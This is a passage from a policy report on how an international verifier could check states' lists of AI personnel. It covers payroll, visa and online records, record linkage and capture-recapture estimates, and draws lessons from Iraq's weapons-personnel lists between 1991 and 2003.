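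| Code repositories | Hosting companies | Names, email addresses and dates | People who write private code | Public projects only |
| Professional networks | Companies such as LinkedIn | Career histories | People without profiles | Mostly |

Payroll is the best single check, because few people work for long without pay. American employers must report each new hire to a state agency within 20 days. The reports are meant to help collect child support, but the federal government combines them with quarterly wage records in one directory. British employers report wages to the tax office on or before each payday. Either government could check the lists that companies send to its national authority against these records.

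A foreign verifier could not check the list against American tax records, because American law strictly limits who may see them. Congress would probably have to create an exception, and it might refuse. The verifier could instead read a company's payroll on site and compare it with the bank's record of payments, which the company cannot edit. Salaries can also expose a misleading job title. If Tarnwell, this report's fictional developer, paid a marketing analyst $900,000 a year, an inspector would want to interview him about his work.

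Some staff numbers in China are public, at least in principle. Chinese companies pay into state insurance funds for pensions, medical care and unemployment. 工商总局's *关于在企业年报中增加社保和统计事项有关问题的通知* (2016), a notice from the company regulator and two other agencies, requires companies to state in their annual reports which types of insurance they pay for and how many staff they insure, but lets them keep the amounts private. Legalmondo's *How to Find Company Information in China*, a legal guide last updated in October 2025, confirms that users can look up these reports in the national company register.

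Practice seems to differ from the rule. China Checkup, which offers a guide to Chinese company reports, says the insurance section is usually not public. Companies can also choose whether to publish their total headcount. In its 2022 register filing (*2022年度報告*), 中盈盛達, a loan-guarantee company in Guangdong, marked that field "company chooses not to publish". According to Bellingcat's *China-related resources*, a guide for investigators, one commercial database gives overseas users only basic facts about a company unless they register with a Chinese mobile number. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that Chinese authorities have restricted access to databases and now disclose less.

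The published numbers are also old. *企业数据填报“一件事”操作指南* (2026), a filing guide from the city government of Xinyang in Henan province, gives companies from January to June to report on the previous year. A company that hired 60 engineers in January 2026 would not have to report them until June 2027.

Officials check the reports of at least 3 percent of companies, drawn at random, under the *企业公示信息抽查办法* (2014, revised March 2025) from China's market regulator (国家市场监督管理总局). If they draw 3 percent once a year, an average company has an 86 percent chance of going five years without a check. Companies must also get approval before they publish anything that touches on state secrets or national security, under the *企业信息公示暂行条例* (2014) from China's cabinet (国务院). A military AI laboratory is therefore unlikely to appear at all.

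The total number of staff a company insures can reveal only crude errors in its declaration. If a Chinese developer declared 180 staff in covered roles but insured 150 people, the state would have to explain the difference. If it insured 400, the total would prove little, since the other 220 might work in roles outside the agreement, such as accounting. The totals could be more useful for finding companies that nobody had declared. For example, a firm with 60 insured staff, no visible product and an office beside a large data center would be worth checking.

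China's Social Insurance Law (全国人大常委会, *中华人民共和国社会保险法*, 2010) gives individuals the right to look up their own contribution records, which the public cannot see. A verifier could ask an engineer to do this during an interview and show which employers had paid contributions for her. This would check her entry on the list without anyone handing over a database. The record might still show the wrong employer, because some Chinese companies insure staff in other cities through an agent.

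### Work visas

Visa records are useful where developers recruit abroad. Before an American company can sponsor someone for an H-1B, the main skilled-worker visa, it must file a form with the Labor Department. Every quarter, the department publishes data from these forms, including the employer, job title, wage, work address and number of positions. Anyone can download the data, so it is one of the few staff records that a rival government can already see without asking. If an unknown company filed for 15 reinforcement learning engineers at a warehouse address, a verifier could start by asking about that site.

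The files do not name the workers, and a company can file for a job it never fills. They also exclude citizens, permanent residents and people on other visas, including the one for "extraordinary ability" that some leading researchers use. Britain publishes the names of companies that are allowed to sponsor foreign workers but not how many each one employs.

Governments hold far more visa data than they publish, including the names of visa holders and usually the dates they enter and leave the country. A national authority could check every foreign citizen on its list quite easily, and it could search the visa records of declared companies for covered staff missing from the list. It would have no equivalent records for its own citizens, who don't need permission to take a job.

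### Papers, contributor lists and code

Scientific papers exposed many undisclosed affiliations in the NIH cases, but they would be less useful for AI because leading companies publish little. Patents name every inventor and usually give a town of residence, but patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing, so they would not show who had recently started work on an idea. Governments can also keep sensitive patents secret.

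Papers can also be misleading on purpose. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, written for an IAEA symposium, warns that deliberate falsehoods could compromise the analysis of open sources, including scientific literature. A state could give a secret engineer a false affiliation on a harmless paper. Analysts should look for a second source before they rely on a paper.

A verifier could look for AI researchers who used to publish several papers a year and have stopped. Most would have joined companies that discourage publishing, and the staff list should include them. Any who were not on the list would be worth asking about. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed a similar change in 1942, when leading American scientists stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin.

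A verifier that saved contributor lists before an agreement took effect would hold several thousand names that no state could alter. The lists would go out of date as new people entered the field, and companies might stop publishing them once they knew a verifier was reading them.

Conference organizers know who registered, where they said they worked and often which of them needed a letter to support a visa application. Since organizers are mostly private bodies outside the declaring state's control, their records could be good evidence. But researchers have not agreed to share this information with a verifier, and many might stop attending if organizers shared it. The verifier could avoid some of the harm by asking only whether specific people had registered, and only when it already had a reason to ask.

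Programmers keep and share software in online code repositories, and Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, records a name, an email address and a time with each change. If a developer's email address appears on changes most working days until March and then stops appearing, the developer probably changed jobs or moved to private work. But Git normally accepts any name and address that a user types in. Most covered work would also happen in private repositories, so the public records would mostly identify people who share tools with other companies.

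### How well career profiles identify AI workers

Professional networks cover more people than any other source outside government. LinkedIn has more than 1.2 billion profiles. Commercial suppliers such as Revelio Labs compile online profiles into databases of jobs, employers and dates. Economists, including Li and colleagues, use these databases to trace how AI workers move between companies. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) used more than 460 million Revelio job records to study hiring among 16,000 American companies.

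These studies look for patterns across thousands of companies, so mistakes about individuals matter less than they would in verification. Li and colleagues searched for 213 AI terms and counted jobs with no usable text as unrelated to AI. Many engineers at leading AI companies have the title "member of technical staff," and the method would presumably miss those who left the description blank.

The data are also weakest for the people who matter most to an agreement. Li and colleagues ended their study in 2022 because job-move records get worse after that year, and they caution that online profiles may represent countries unevenly. LinkedIn closed its last Chinese app in 2023, and most Chinese professionals use local services. A verifier that relied on LinkedIn would therefore check American declarations much more closely than Chinese ones.

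Schons and colleagues give a better idea of accuracy for individuals because they compared automated methods with human judgments. Their best keyword filter found 63 of the 153 machine-learning experts and wrongly accepted 45 of the 432 other people. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, found 90 of the experts and wrongly accepted 11 others. Combining six methods gave better results, but they were still not accurate enough for finding rare experts among millions of people.

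The combined method would be much more useful for checking the staff of a known AI developer. If half the staff were experts, 91 percent of the people the method accepted would be experts.

Headcounts from different sources can conflict. Schons and colleagues got profiles from a commercial supplier and compared the number for each company with LinkedIn's count. They discarded the language models' results for any company where the two counts differed by more than a factor of three. They also could not link profiles to publications or code at scale, which a verifier would have to do to combine its sources.

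### Matching records to people

Record linkage means working out which entries in separate databases refer to the same person. Outside records do not use the national authority's identifier, which would let a computer match them instantly, so the verifier has to rely on names, employers and dates. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's national statistics office, set out the standard method in 1969.

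Analysts first put both databases into the same form, for example by treating "GDM" and "Google DeepMind" as one employer. They then choose which pairs of records to compare. A declaration of 5,000 people and an outside list of 5,000 make 25 million possible pairs, so analysts usually compare only those that share something, such as the first letter of the surname. Next, they score each pair by how strongly its similarities suggest a match. They accept pairs with high scores as the same person, reject those with low scores, and review the rest by hand.

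How strongly a matching name counts as evidence depends heavily on how common the name is. If both lists cover the same 5,000 people, the odds that a given outside record belongs to a given declared person start at about 1 to 5,000. Suppose that, because of spelling variations, only 90 percent of true matches have identical names. If one person in a million is called Ingrid Dahl, agreement on that name multiplies the odds by 900,000, raising them to 180 to 1, or a more than 99 percent chance of a match.

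One person in 1,000 on such a list might be named Wei Zhang. Agreement on that name multiplies the odds by only 900, and the probability of a match is 15 percent. If the employers also agree, and this is nine times as common among true pairs as among false ones, the probability rises to 62 percent. If the start dates are also in the same month, and this is 20 times as common among true pairs, it rises to 97 percent. Without the start date, the verifier would be wrong about more than a third of such matches, which is a good reason to keep that field in the declaration.

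Transliteration, the conversion of a name from one script to another, makes the problem worse. The surname 张 is Zhang in mainland China, often Cheung in Hong Kong and often Chang in Taiwan. Chang can also stand for other Chinese surnames and for a Korean one. An engineer may put her given name before her surname on her profile and after it in her passport, and go by "Grace" at work. Declaring names in their original script as well as in Latin letters would prevent many of these errors with almost no extra work.

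Outdated profiles would cause mismatches even if every profile were linked to the right person. At 20 percent annual turnover, a three-month delay in updating would leave nearly 5 percent of profiles listing the wrong employer.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose an honest declaration lists 5,000 people and an outside record wrongly disagrees with 3 percent of the entries. The verifier will get 150 false alarms. If each takes four hours to resolve, including the employer's time, the check will take 600 hours, which is manageable once a year. If the verifier repeated the check every quarter without keeping the explanations it had already received, it would handle 600 false alarms a year.

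The larger problem is that real alarms would be hard to pick out among the false ones. If the list also contained ten false entries and the check caught eight, only 8 of 158 alarms, about 5 percent, would be real. An analyst who had heard 100 innocent explanations in a row might not examine the next one carefully.

Flagging an entry only when two records disagree with it would greatly reduce false alarms. If errors in the two records were independent, both would wrongly disagree with 0.09 percent of entries, producing four or five false alarms instead of 150. The verifier would catch about six of the ten false entries instead of eight, but most of its alarms would be real. However, errors are often not independent. For example, a woman declared under her married name who publishes under her maiden name will not match her entry in any list of papers, patents or conference speakers.

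False alarms would also fall disproportionately on people with common Chinese or Korean names, and many Chinese-born scientists in the United States already fear investigation because of the disclosure cases. The verifier should confirm that two records describe the same person before it contacts an employer, as the National Science Foundation does. It should also measure how its error rates differ between groups of names.

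The verifier could prioritize alarms by what each person is capable of doing. The IAEA estimates how long a state would take to follow each possible route to a bomb, and checks the short routes more often and more thoroughly. The AI verifier should likewise investigate a mismatch in the entry of someone who had led a large training run before one in the entry of a junior data engineer.

Checking whether anyone is missing from the list raises far more alarms than checking the entries on it. If states declared 5,000 of the 20,900 AI staff whom Zeki Data counted at ten companies, almost 16,000 would be undeclared. Most would fall outside the agreement's criteria, but the verifier could not tell which ones from their job titles. It would do better to ask each company why certain groups were left off the list than to ask about individuals.

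### Estimating how many people are missing

A statistical method called capture-recapture can estimate how many people are missing from a list without identifying them. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They tag and release one batch, then catch another. If a fifth of the second batch have tags, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

A verifier can estimate how many people a declaration omits by comparing it with an independent list. Suppose a state declares 4,000 people, and the verifier compiles 1,500 names of covered people from papers and contributor lists. If 1,200 of those names, or 80 percent, are on the declaration, then it probably includes about 80 percent of everyone who should be on it. The estimated total is therefore 4,000 / 0.8 = 5,000, so about 1,000 people are missing, including the 300 whose names the verifier already has.

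With these numbers, the margin of error from chance alone is only about 100 people either way. Mistakes in the lists or in matching them matter much more. If the linkage missed 60 of the 1,200 matches, the estimate would rise to 4,000 × 1,500 / 1,140, or about 5,260, adding 260 missing people who do not exist. If 150 of the names on the outside list belonged to students whom the agreement did not cover, the correct estimate would be 4,000 × 1,350 / 1,200 = 4,500. Both mistakes inflate the estimate, so an honest state would have good reason to dispute the first figure it received.

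The method also assumes that being on one list does not affect someone's chance of being on the other. This assumption fails for the people a verifier most wants to find. If the state also has 1,000 engineers in a secret project, none of whom publish, the true total is 6,000. But the declaration still has 4,000 names, the outside list 1,500 and the overlap 1,200, so the estimate stays at 5,000. The declaration appears to cover 80 percent of the workforce but actually covers 67 percent. Even if 20 of the secret engineers appeared on the outside list, the estimate would rise only to about 5,070.

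A state could also lower the estimate if it knew which names were on the verifier's outside list. Suppose it declared the 300 missing names. The declaration would grow to 4,300, all 1,500 outside names would match, and the estimate would fall to 4,300, leaving out the 700 people on neither list. The verifier should therefore keep its outside list secret and make the comparison before it asks about anyone.

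A third list can reveal some of these problems. If people on the conference list are much more likely than others to be on the publication list, statisticians can estimate that connection and correct for it, but they cannot correct for people who are on none of the lists. The estimate is best treated as a rough minimum, provided that records are matched well across the lists and the outside lists contain only covered people. A large estimated gap would be a good reason to investigate, but a small one would give almost no information about secret projects.

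### Records that the declaring state controls

The state that submits the declaration also controls its tax office, social insurance fund and company register. If it wanted to hide an engineer, it could change those records too, and their agreement with the list would then mean little. Records the state does not control are better evidence, even when they are less complete. The IAEA is similarly cautious about information from other governments. According to Barletta and colleagues, it makes limited use of information that third parties volunteer, and only after checking it independently.

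Official records still have some value because, like a company's badge and login records, they are hard to falsify consistently. To hide 60 engineers completely, a state might have to change their tax, pension and medical insurance records, and keep changing them as the engineers married, moved or fell ill. The engineers and some clerks would notice. A state might find it easier to leave the records alone and give the engineers an ordinary-looking employer.

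News reports suggest that Chinese authorities already know a good deal about the country's leading AI staff. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that authorities had told top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, and that those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. To give such instructions, officials must know who these people are. The Information, an American technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some research staff. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither described a national register of AI engineers.

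The United States can also sort people by subject. In May 2025 it announced that it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in "critical fields," and its student visa system records what each student studies. Neither government could credibly claim to be unable to find its declared companies' most important researchers. Travel limits would also weaken the outside checks, because researchers who stay at home do not apply for foreign visas or attend conferences abroad.

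The best evidence about one state's researchers may be in another state's files. Chinese citizens who apply for American visas usually have to give their employer, education and past jobs, and China cannot alter those answers. American agencies could compare them with a Chinese declaration, although they would hesitate to share them with an international verifier. China has similar information about American researchers who visit, though fewer of them do. Older records are especially valuable because they date from before anyone had a reason to hide. In 2002, United Nations inspectors could tell that Iraq's list of weapons scientists was too short because they had names from earlier inspections.

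A verifier could start from outside records and check the state's against them. It might draw 50 names at random from contributor lists it had saved before the agreement, and ask the state to show where each person now works and who pays them. If 5 percent of the people on those lists had moved to secret work, the draw would include at least one of them 92 percent of the time. The state would then have to name an employer for that person that the verifier could visit. To hide the purpose of the draw, the verifier could repeat it every few months with new names, and interview a few people whose records looked ordinary.

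## Iraq's lists of weapons personnel, 1991 to 2003

Iraq is the closest precedent for a personnel declaration under an AI agreement. In 2002 its government had to tell an international body who had worked on banned programs, and inspectors compared its list with names that the UN had been collecting since 1991. Many of those names were missing from Iraq's list, which the United States treated as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles.

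### What Iraq had to declare

In April 1991, Security Council Resolution 687 set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. It required Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles, and to give them up under supervision. The IAEA checked the nuclear part, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), checked the rest. The Council would lift its sanctions only after the work was complete. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, the Council kept them in place through forty reviews between 1991 and August 1998.

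Iraq's first declaration was due within 15 days and had to give the locations, amounts and types of banned items, but not the names of staff. In August 1991, after inspectors had caught Iraq hiding equipment, the Council demanded a "full, final and complete" disclosure and access to any records the inspectors wanted. Inspectors soon got more names from the records than from the declarations.

During the 1990s, Iraq submitted several declarations about its weapons programs, which named some but not all of the people who worked in them. Iraq handed over a draft of the nuclear declaration in March 1996, a little over three months after the IAEA asked for it, according to Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate's *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997). By Iraq's count, IAEA teams had carried out 573 inspections by July 1997. The teams also questioned former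 staff, including people who had worked on the secret nuclear program, according to an IAEA report from the United Nations (1997). Inspectors used these interviews to compile their own record of who had done what.

### The 1991 standoff over personnel files

Inspectors got some of their best information about staff from records they seized. Early on September 23, 1991, David Kay, an American political scientist working for the IAEA, led a team into a building in Baghdad on short notice and found records of a nuclear weapons program. Iraqi officials blocked the exit and refused to let the papers leave, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Issues Statement Following Consultations on Iraqi Nuclear Weapons Inspection Question* (1991), and then confiscated some of them. The next day the team searched a second records office and refused to give back what it took. Iraq kept the 44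 inspectors in the parking lot for four days, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. They slept in cars and buses until Iraqi soldiers withdrew and let them keep the files, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Ends Siege of U.N. Nuclear Arms Inspectors*.

The papers included personnel files. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM, said the files showed who the key scientists were and how many people the nuclear program employed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspection Team Hails Compromise From Iraqi Leadership*. He wanted the files in order to learn how complex the organization was and "how it hangs together."

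Iraq's complaints support his account. Its ambassador protested that inspectors had photocopied the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff, according to the UN's catalog entry for the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1991). The foreign minister, Ahmed Hussein, wrote in the United Nations' *Carta de fecha 2 de octubre de 1991 dirigida al Secretario General* (1991) that Kay had insisted on knowing who wrote technical reports, that inspectors had photographed employees' license plates, and that these actions endangered the staff and their families.

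Iraq had some reason to worry about who would see the names. For the first two days of the standoff, inspectors described some of the documents to American officials by satellite telephone, until UN headquarters told them to stop, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Concedes Inspectors Relayed Iraqi Nuclear Data to Washington* (1991). By Iraq's count, 27 of the 44 inspectors were American. If a verifier of an AI agreement drew most of its inspectors from one country, other countries would hesitate to give it names.

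Hussein also suggested that the inspectors had planted papers, and he accepted as genuine only papers that appeared on a numbered Iraqi list or in a later inventory. An inspector who copies a company's staff records should therefore leave with an inventory that both sides have signed.

The team brought out about 45,000 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Sleuth Credits Allied Data on Iraq*. The seized papers did not cover the year to June 1991, but four years later Iraq gave the IAEA a 198-page progress report on the bomb design team for that year. Iraq had issued the report on September 10, 1991, about two weeks before the standoff, so the most recent account of the team already existed when inspectors were searching for it.

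The scale of Iraq's nuclear program surprised the inspectors. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that it had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. By comparison, Scher and colleagues estimate 5,000 technical staff for top AI companies.

### The wording of Resolution 1441

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for nearly four years. The Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had run the IAEA. On November 8, 2002, the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a last chance to comply.

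Paragraph 7 of *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002), as published by the Arms Control Association, gave inspectors the right to obtain from Iraq "the names of all personnel," current and former, associated with its chemical, biological, nuclear and ballistic missile programs and "the associated research, development, and production facilities."

The paragraph's wording is broad. It does not define "associated," so a cook at a missile factory in 1985 might qualify, and it sets no cutoff date for former staff and no deadline for the list. Iraq had to provide names when inspectors asked for them, but the paragraph does not mention jobs, dates or current employers, so a list could satisfy it without showing whether anyone named was still making weapons.

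The penalties were also unclear. Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in Iraq's declarations, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further "material breach," the diplomatic term for a violation serious enough to justify a strong response. Council members disagreed about which violations would justify war. Nobody had specified how many missing names would count, or whether paragraph 4 covered lists provided on request as declarations.

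### From the request to the list

Iraq submitted its main declaration, of about 12,000 pages, on December 7. It left names out of several chapters, explaining that it expected a separate request for them. Blix had told Iraqi officials in Baghdad in November that he would make one. He sent the request on December 12 in a letter to General Amir Al-Saadi, an adviser to Saddam Hussein.

Blix explained the request to the Security Council a week later, in a briefing reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Provisional Assessments of Iraq Weapons Declaration, December 19* (2002). He wanted the names by the end of the year and suggested that Iraq proceed "in pyramid fashion," from the leaders of each program down through managers, scientists and engineers to technicians, leaving out ordinary workers. This made the job manageable, and even an incomplete list would begin with the people who knew most.

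Even this simple rule left some doubt about who belonged in the lowest layer. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that two days before the briefing, the inspectors' spokesman in Baghdad, Hiro Ueki, told reporters that the list should go down to scientists and engineers. He did not mention technicians, who could easily outnumber the scientists in a weapons program. An AI agreement that used a pyramid would need to define its lowest layer in writing, or states could honestly submit lists of very different lengths.

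Blix wanted names so that inspectors could choose people to interview and find out where the former biological weapons staff were working. In January he added that it could be useful to learn that they had moved to peaceful jobs. The list could therefore have helped Iraq show that it had stopped its weapons work, if it had been detailed enough.

On December 28, sixteen days after the letter, Iraq handed over a list of more than 500 names covering all four types of program, according to the inspectors' joint press statement (IAEA 2002). Before the list arrived, another report in Dawn had suggested it might contain thousands.

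### How inspectors judged the list

Blix reported on the list to the Security Council on January 27, 2003, in a statement that the US State Department distributed as *More Work Remains on Iraqi Disarmament, Blix Says* (2003). He said Iraq had provided about 400 names for its chemical, biological and missile programs. Through interviews, documents and other sources, UNSCOM had learned of more than 3,500 people in the same programs. After Blix complained in Baghdad, Iraq added about 80 names.

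The figures of 400 and 500 are consistent because they cover different programs. Blix left the nuclear names to the IAEA because UNMOVIC was not responsible for nuclear weapons. If both counts come from the same list, the nuclear part had roughly 100 names.

| | Chemical, biological and missile programs | Nuclear program |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's list, December 28, 2002 | About 400 | Roughly 100 (the difference between the two published totals) |
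| Names added by January 27, 2003 | About 80 | None reported |
| Known or estimated from earlier work | More than 3,500 names | 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers |

When Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, made the case against Iraq at the Security Council on February 5, he compared about 500 Iraqi names with the 3,500 known to UNSCOM. The first number included the nuclear program, but the second did not. The correct comparison was worse for Iraq. Even with the additions, it had listed 480 people against 3,500, or about 14 percent.

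That percentage overstates the omissions, however. UNSCOM's 3,500 included anyone inspectors had interviewed or found named in a document, so some were probably ordinary workers whom Blix had told Iraq to leave out. Others may have died or emigrated. Blix also did not report how many of Iraq's names were already among the 3,500. But Iraq's list could have been complete only if about 3,000 of the people UNSCOM knew of fell outside the request, which is hard to believe.

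Comparing the list with Iraq's own earlier declaration was a smaller check but provided better evidence. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman*, dated February 28, 2003, called the list inadequate because it "did not even include all those" whom Iraq had named in that declaration. Iraq could have argued that UNSCOM's documents were wrong or that a particular technician was too junior to list. It would have had much more trouble explaining why it had named someone as part of a weapons program in the 1990s but not in 2002.

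By the end of February, Iraq had extended the missile part of the list and said it was ready to extend the other parts. UNMOVIC was still pursuing the matter.

### Lists of people who destroyed weapons

Iraq claimed to have destroyed many of its banned weapons in the summer of 1991, including about 8,500 liters of anthrax, without telling inspectors. It had little paperwork to prove this. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council in December 2002 that most of the questions about Iraq's weapons remained open because Iraq's account lacked evidence. He said inspectors had information contradicting that account in only a few cases.

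In February 2003 Iraq gave inspectors lists of people who had helped destroy chemical, biological and missile items. Blix told the Council on February 14 that the chemical list had 83 names. A list like this is a good way to test a specific claim, because inspectors can ask several people separately which trucks they used, where they dug the pits and how many bombs went in, then compare the answers with what is in the ground. Iraq was excavating one of the declared destruction sites, where it reported finding two complete bombs and the remains of 118 others.

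UNMOVIC said in its February report that credible interviews might help establish how much Iraq had destroyed, but that nobody could know whether they would until they had taken place. Inspectors left Iraq on March 18, two days before the invasion, with the quantities still unresolved.

An AI agreement could use lists of participants in the same way. Suppose Tarnwell, the fictional developer, claimed to have deleted a banned model. The state could name the engineers who deleted the copies, and the verifier could question them separately and check their accounts against the storage system's logs. The list would need perhaps ten names, so it would reveal much less than a full declaration. These checks could not prove that nobody had kept another copy, just as finding broken bombs in a pit could not prove that Iraq had no others.

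Iraq's lists came oddly late. If Iraq had destroyed the weapons, the people listed were its best witnesses, and it had an obvious interest in presenting them years earlier. UNMOVIC found it "hard to understand" why Iraq had not taken several helpful steps sooner.

### What the missing names proved

The names missing from Iraq's lists proved that it had not given inspectors everything they were entitled to. But the omissions were poor evidence that Iraq had a weapons program in 2003, as the postwar search showed.

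David Kay returned to Iraq in 2003 to lead the American search, the Iraq Survey Group. In October he reported that it had so far found no nuclear, biological or chemical weapons (RFE/RL, *Inspectors Find No WMD In Iraq*, 2003). He had also found no evidence that Saddam had tried to rebuild a nuclear weapons program after inspectors left in 1998 (The Washington Times, 2003). When he resigned in January 2004, he said of the stockpiles supposedly produced after the Gulf War, "I don't think they existed" (SourceWatch, *David A. Kay*).

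One explanation for the short list is concealment. Kay told Congress that Iraq had clearly violated Resolution 1441 and that many officials had been told to hide material, according to the Acronym Institute. His team found destroyed hard drives and burned files in offices and laboratories, a pattern he thought was deliberate, according to the Arms Control Association's *Deconstructed*. Blix had similar evidence before the war. In January 2003 inspectors found about 3,000 pages in a scientist's home, many of them about enriching uranium with lasers. Iraq had also removed a table about imports of bacterial growth material from a document it resubmitted, and renumbered the pages. It could easily have left awkward witnesses off the list too.

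Even without any weapons, Iraq could also have been hiding its scientists because it might want to use them again. Charles Duelfer, who succeeded Kay, wrote the Iraq Survey Group's final account, the *Comprehensive Report*. Its chapter *Nuclear* opens with a quotation from Saddam, who wanted the nuclear scientists kept together so that they would be "available when needed."

The other explanation is that the officials who wrote the list could not complete it or were afraid to. They had sixteen days to reconstruct programs that had mostly ended more than a decade earlier. Iraq claimed to have destroyed all its documents on biological weapons. Many former staff had changed jobs, and some had presumably left the country. Officials may have been reluctant to name colleagues because inspectors could ask to interview those people, or even take them and their families abroad, while a brutal government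 monitored what they said.

Neither explanation fits the evidence perfectly. Iraq had its own earlier declarations to copy from, and it found 80 more names within about a week of Blix's January visit, so a lack of time cannot have been the only obstacle. But leaving out people whom inspectors already knew about hid nothing and drew attention to them, which a careful deception would have avoided. Most likely, officials who did not want to cooperate did a careless job, and nobody above them insisted on a better one.

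Suppose that, before seeing Iraq's list, an inspector thought it equally likely that Iraq did or did not have a secret weapons program. Suppose also that Iraq would have submitted a short list, one with names missing, 95 percent of the time if it had a program and 80 percent of the time if it did not. These numbers are invented, but the second should be high because Iraq's declarations had been incomplete for years. Seeing a short list would then raise the probability of a program from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54 percent. The list would be almost no evidence of current weapons, however many names were missing.

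The same omission by a more reliable state would be much stronger evidence of a secret project. If states without one submitted badly incomplete lists only 10 percent of the time, such a list would raise the probability of a secret project from 50 percent to about 90 percent. Verifiers of an AI agreement would therefore need to know how complete an honest state's list usually is. They could learn this by helping several states with their first declarations and counting each state's mistakes before drawing any conclusions about cheating.

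It would also help to distinguish people missing from a list by what the verifier knows about them. A chemist who worked on nerve gas in 1987 and was missing from the 2002 list might have changed jobs by then, perhaps to teach school. The omission would have been far more serious if inspectors had found her working in an undeclared laboratory. For people known only from their past work, the right response was to ask Iraq where they were now and visit some of them, starting with the most senior.

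The IAEA's investigation of aluminum tubes shows how staff can help answer that kind of question. Some American officials believed that Iraq was buying the tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of any use other than making rockets. It had studied design papers, purchase records and minutes of meetings, and interviewed Iraqi personnel. In December 2002 it questioned a metallurgist whom inspectors had found by investigating the tubes. He had never worked on the old nuclear program, so he would not have belonged on a list of its former staff.

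It was a mistake to read the incomplete list as proof of hidden weapons. Iraq's account was unreliable, and Kay later said in testimony published by the Federation of American Scientists that inspectors and intelligence agencies had to work with "incomplete, and often false" data. That was a good reason to keep inspecting. But inspectors had found no weapons program in more than 550 inspections over three months, which was more direct evidence about 2003 than missing names from the 1980s.

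### What made the list checkable

Inspectors could judge Iraq's list mainly because they already had names from seized documents, interviews and Iraq's earlier declarations. UNMOVIC also used information from suppliers, satellite and aerial images, and intelligence from about a dozen countries. The Security Council had compelled Iraq to admit inspectors. Inspectors under an agreement between equals, such as the United States and China, would have only some of these advantages.

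**Seized documents.** No American or Chinese government would let foreign inspectors take 45,000 pages of files from a leading AI company. The closest substitute would be to preserve records before anyone has a reason to change them. Each company could keep a sealed copy of its organization charts, project lists and access records from the three years before the agreement, and give the verifier a hash of the copy, which would expose any later edits. If a dispute arose, the company could show the verifier the relevant pages.

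A new verifier would have no earlier interviews to check a declaration against, while UNMOVIC inherited more than seven years of UNSCOM's work. The new verifier could collect names gradually by asking each person it interviewed who else had worked on a project, so the declaration would be hardest to check in the first year.

UNMOVIC's clearest finding came from comparing two Iraqi accounts of the same past programs, which did not require any seized files. An AI verifier could do the same once a state had submitted more than one declaration. A few years after the baseline declaration, it could ask the state to list everyone who had worked on a particular project before the agreement. Anyone who appeared on only one of the two lists would need an explanation. The state could keep a copy of its first answer and repeat it, so the request should ask for something slightly different, such as the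 people who had worked on a certain training run.

Resolution 1441 was binding on Iraq under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Security Council to impose sanctions or authorize force. The United States and China could each veto such measures against themselves. Each country's main leverage over the other would be the threat to leave the agreement and resume development. That threat is powerful, but it is poorly suited to a case where 40 engineers are left off a list, and each side would know that the other was reluctant to act on it.

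Even under pressure, Iraq gave inspectors access more readily than information. Between November 2002 and February 2003 inspectors visited about 350 sites and were nearly always let in promptly, but they could not get an adequate list of weapons personnel. Blix distinguished between cooperation on "process," such as opening doors, and cooperation on "substance," such as explaining what had happened to the weapons. Inspectors know immediately when they are refused entry, but it may take them months to learn whether someone has told them everything. An AI agreement would rely on voluntary cooperation for its lists even with strong inspection rights.

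A state that joined willingly might cooperate better than Iraq did. Blix contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which had chosen to give up its nuclear weapons and welcomed inspectors to convince others that it had done so. If the United States and China both wanted an AI agreement to last, each would have a similar reason to answer questions about its list quickly. This motive would be weakest in a government that had signed under pressure, or in one whose military wanted the work to continue.

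Smaller countries could end up in a position closer to Iraq's. If the United States and China agreed on limits, they could push the Security Council to impose inspections on a state that refused to join, and their intelligence agencies could supply names to check its list. Inspectors could then check the list more easily, but the officials who wrote it would have more to fear. To get accurate lists from such a state, the Council would probably have to let it add names without penalty for the first few months.

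## How a state could leave people off the list

Iraq's short list omitted thousands of people whom inspectors already knew about. A government hiding an AI project would instead have good reason to declare everyone the verifier could name and omit a small group it could not. The table outlines six ways a state might do this and the trace each may leave.

| How the state omits someone | What it might say if asked | Where a trace may remain |
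|---|---|---|
| Different job title | Her work falls outside the agreement | Computing and access records that do not fit the title |
| Military or classified employer | The work is secret and has nothing to do with the agreement | Several people leaving the same team for no known employer |
| Front company or secondment | He has an ordinary job | A large payroll with few customers, or an unused desk |
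| Work abroad | The other country should list her | The other country's visa and tax records |
| No public record | Nobody by that name does covered work | Universities, teachers and classmates |
| Small vetted team | Nobody is missing | Chips, electricity, and people who turned the job down |

### The traces each omission leaves

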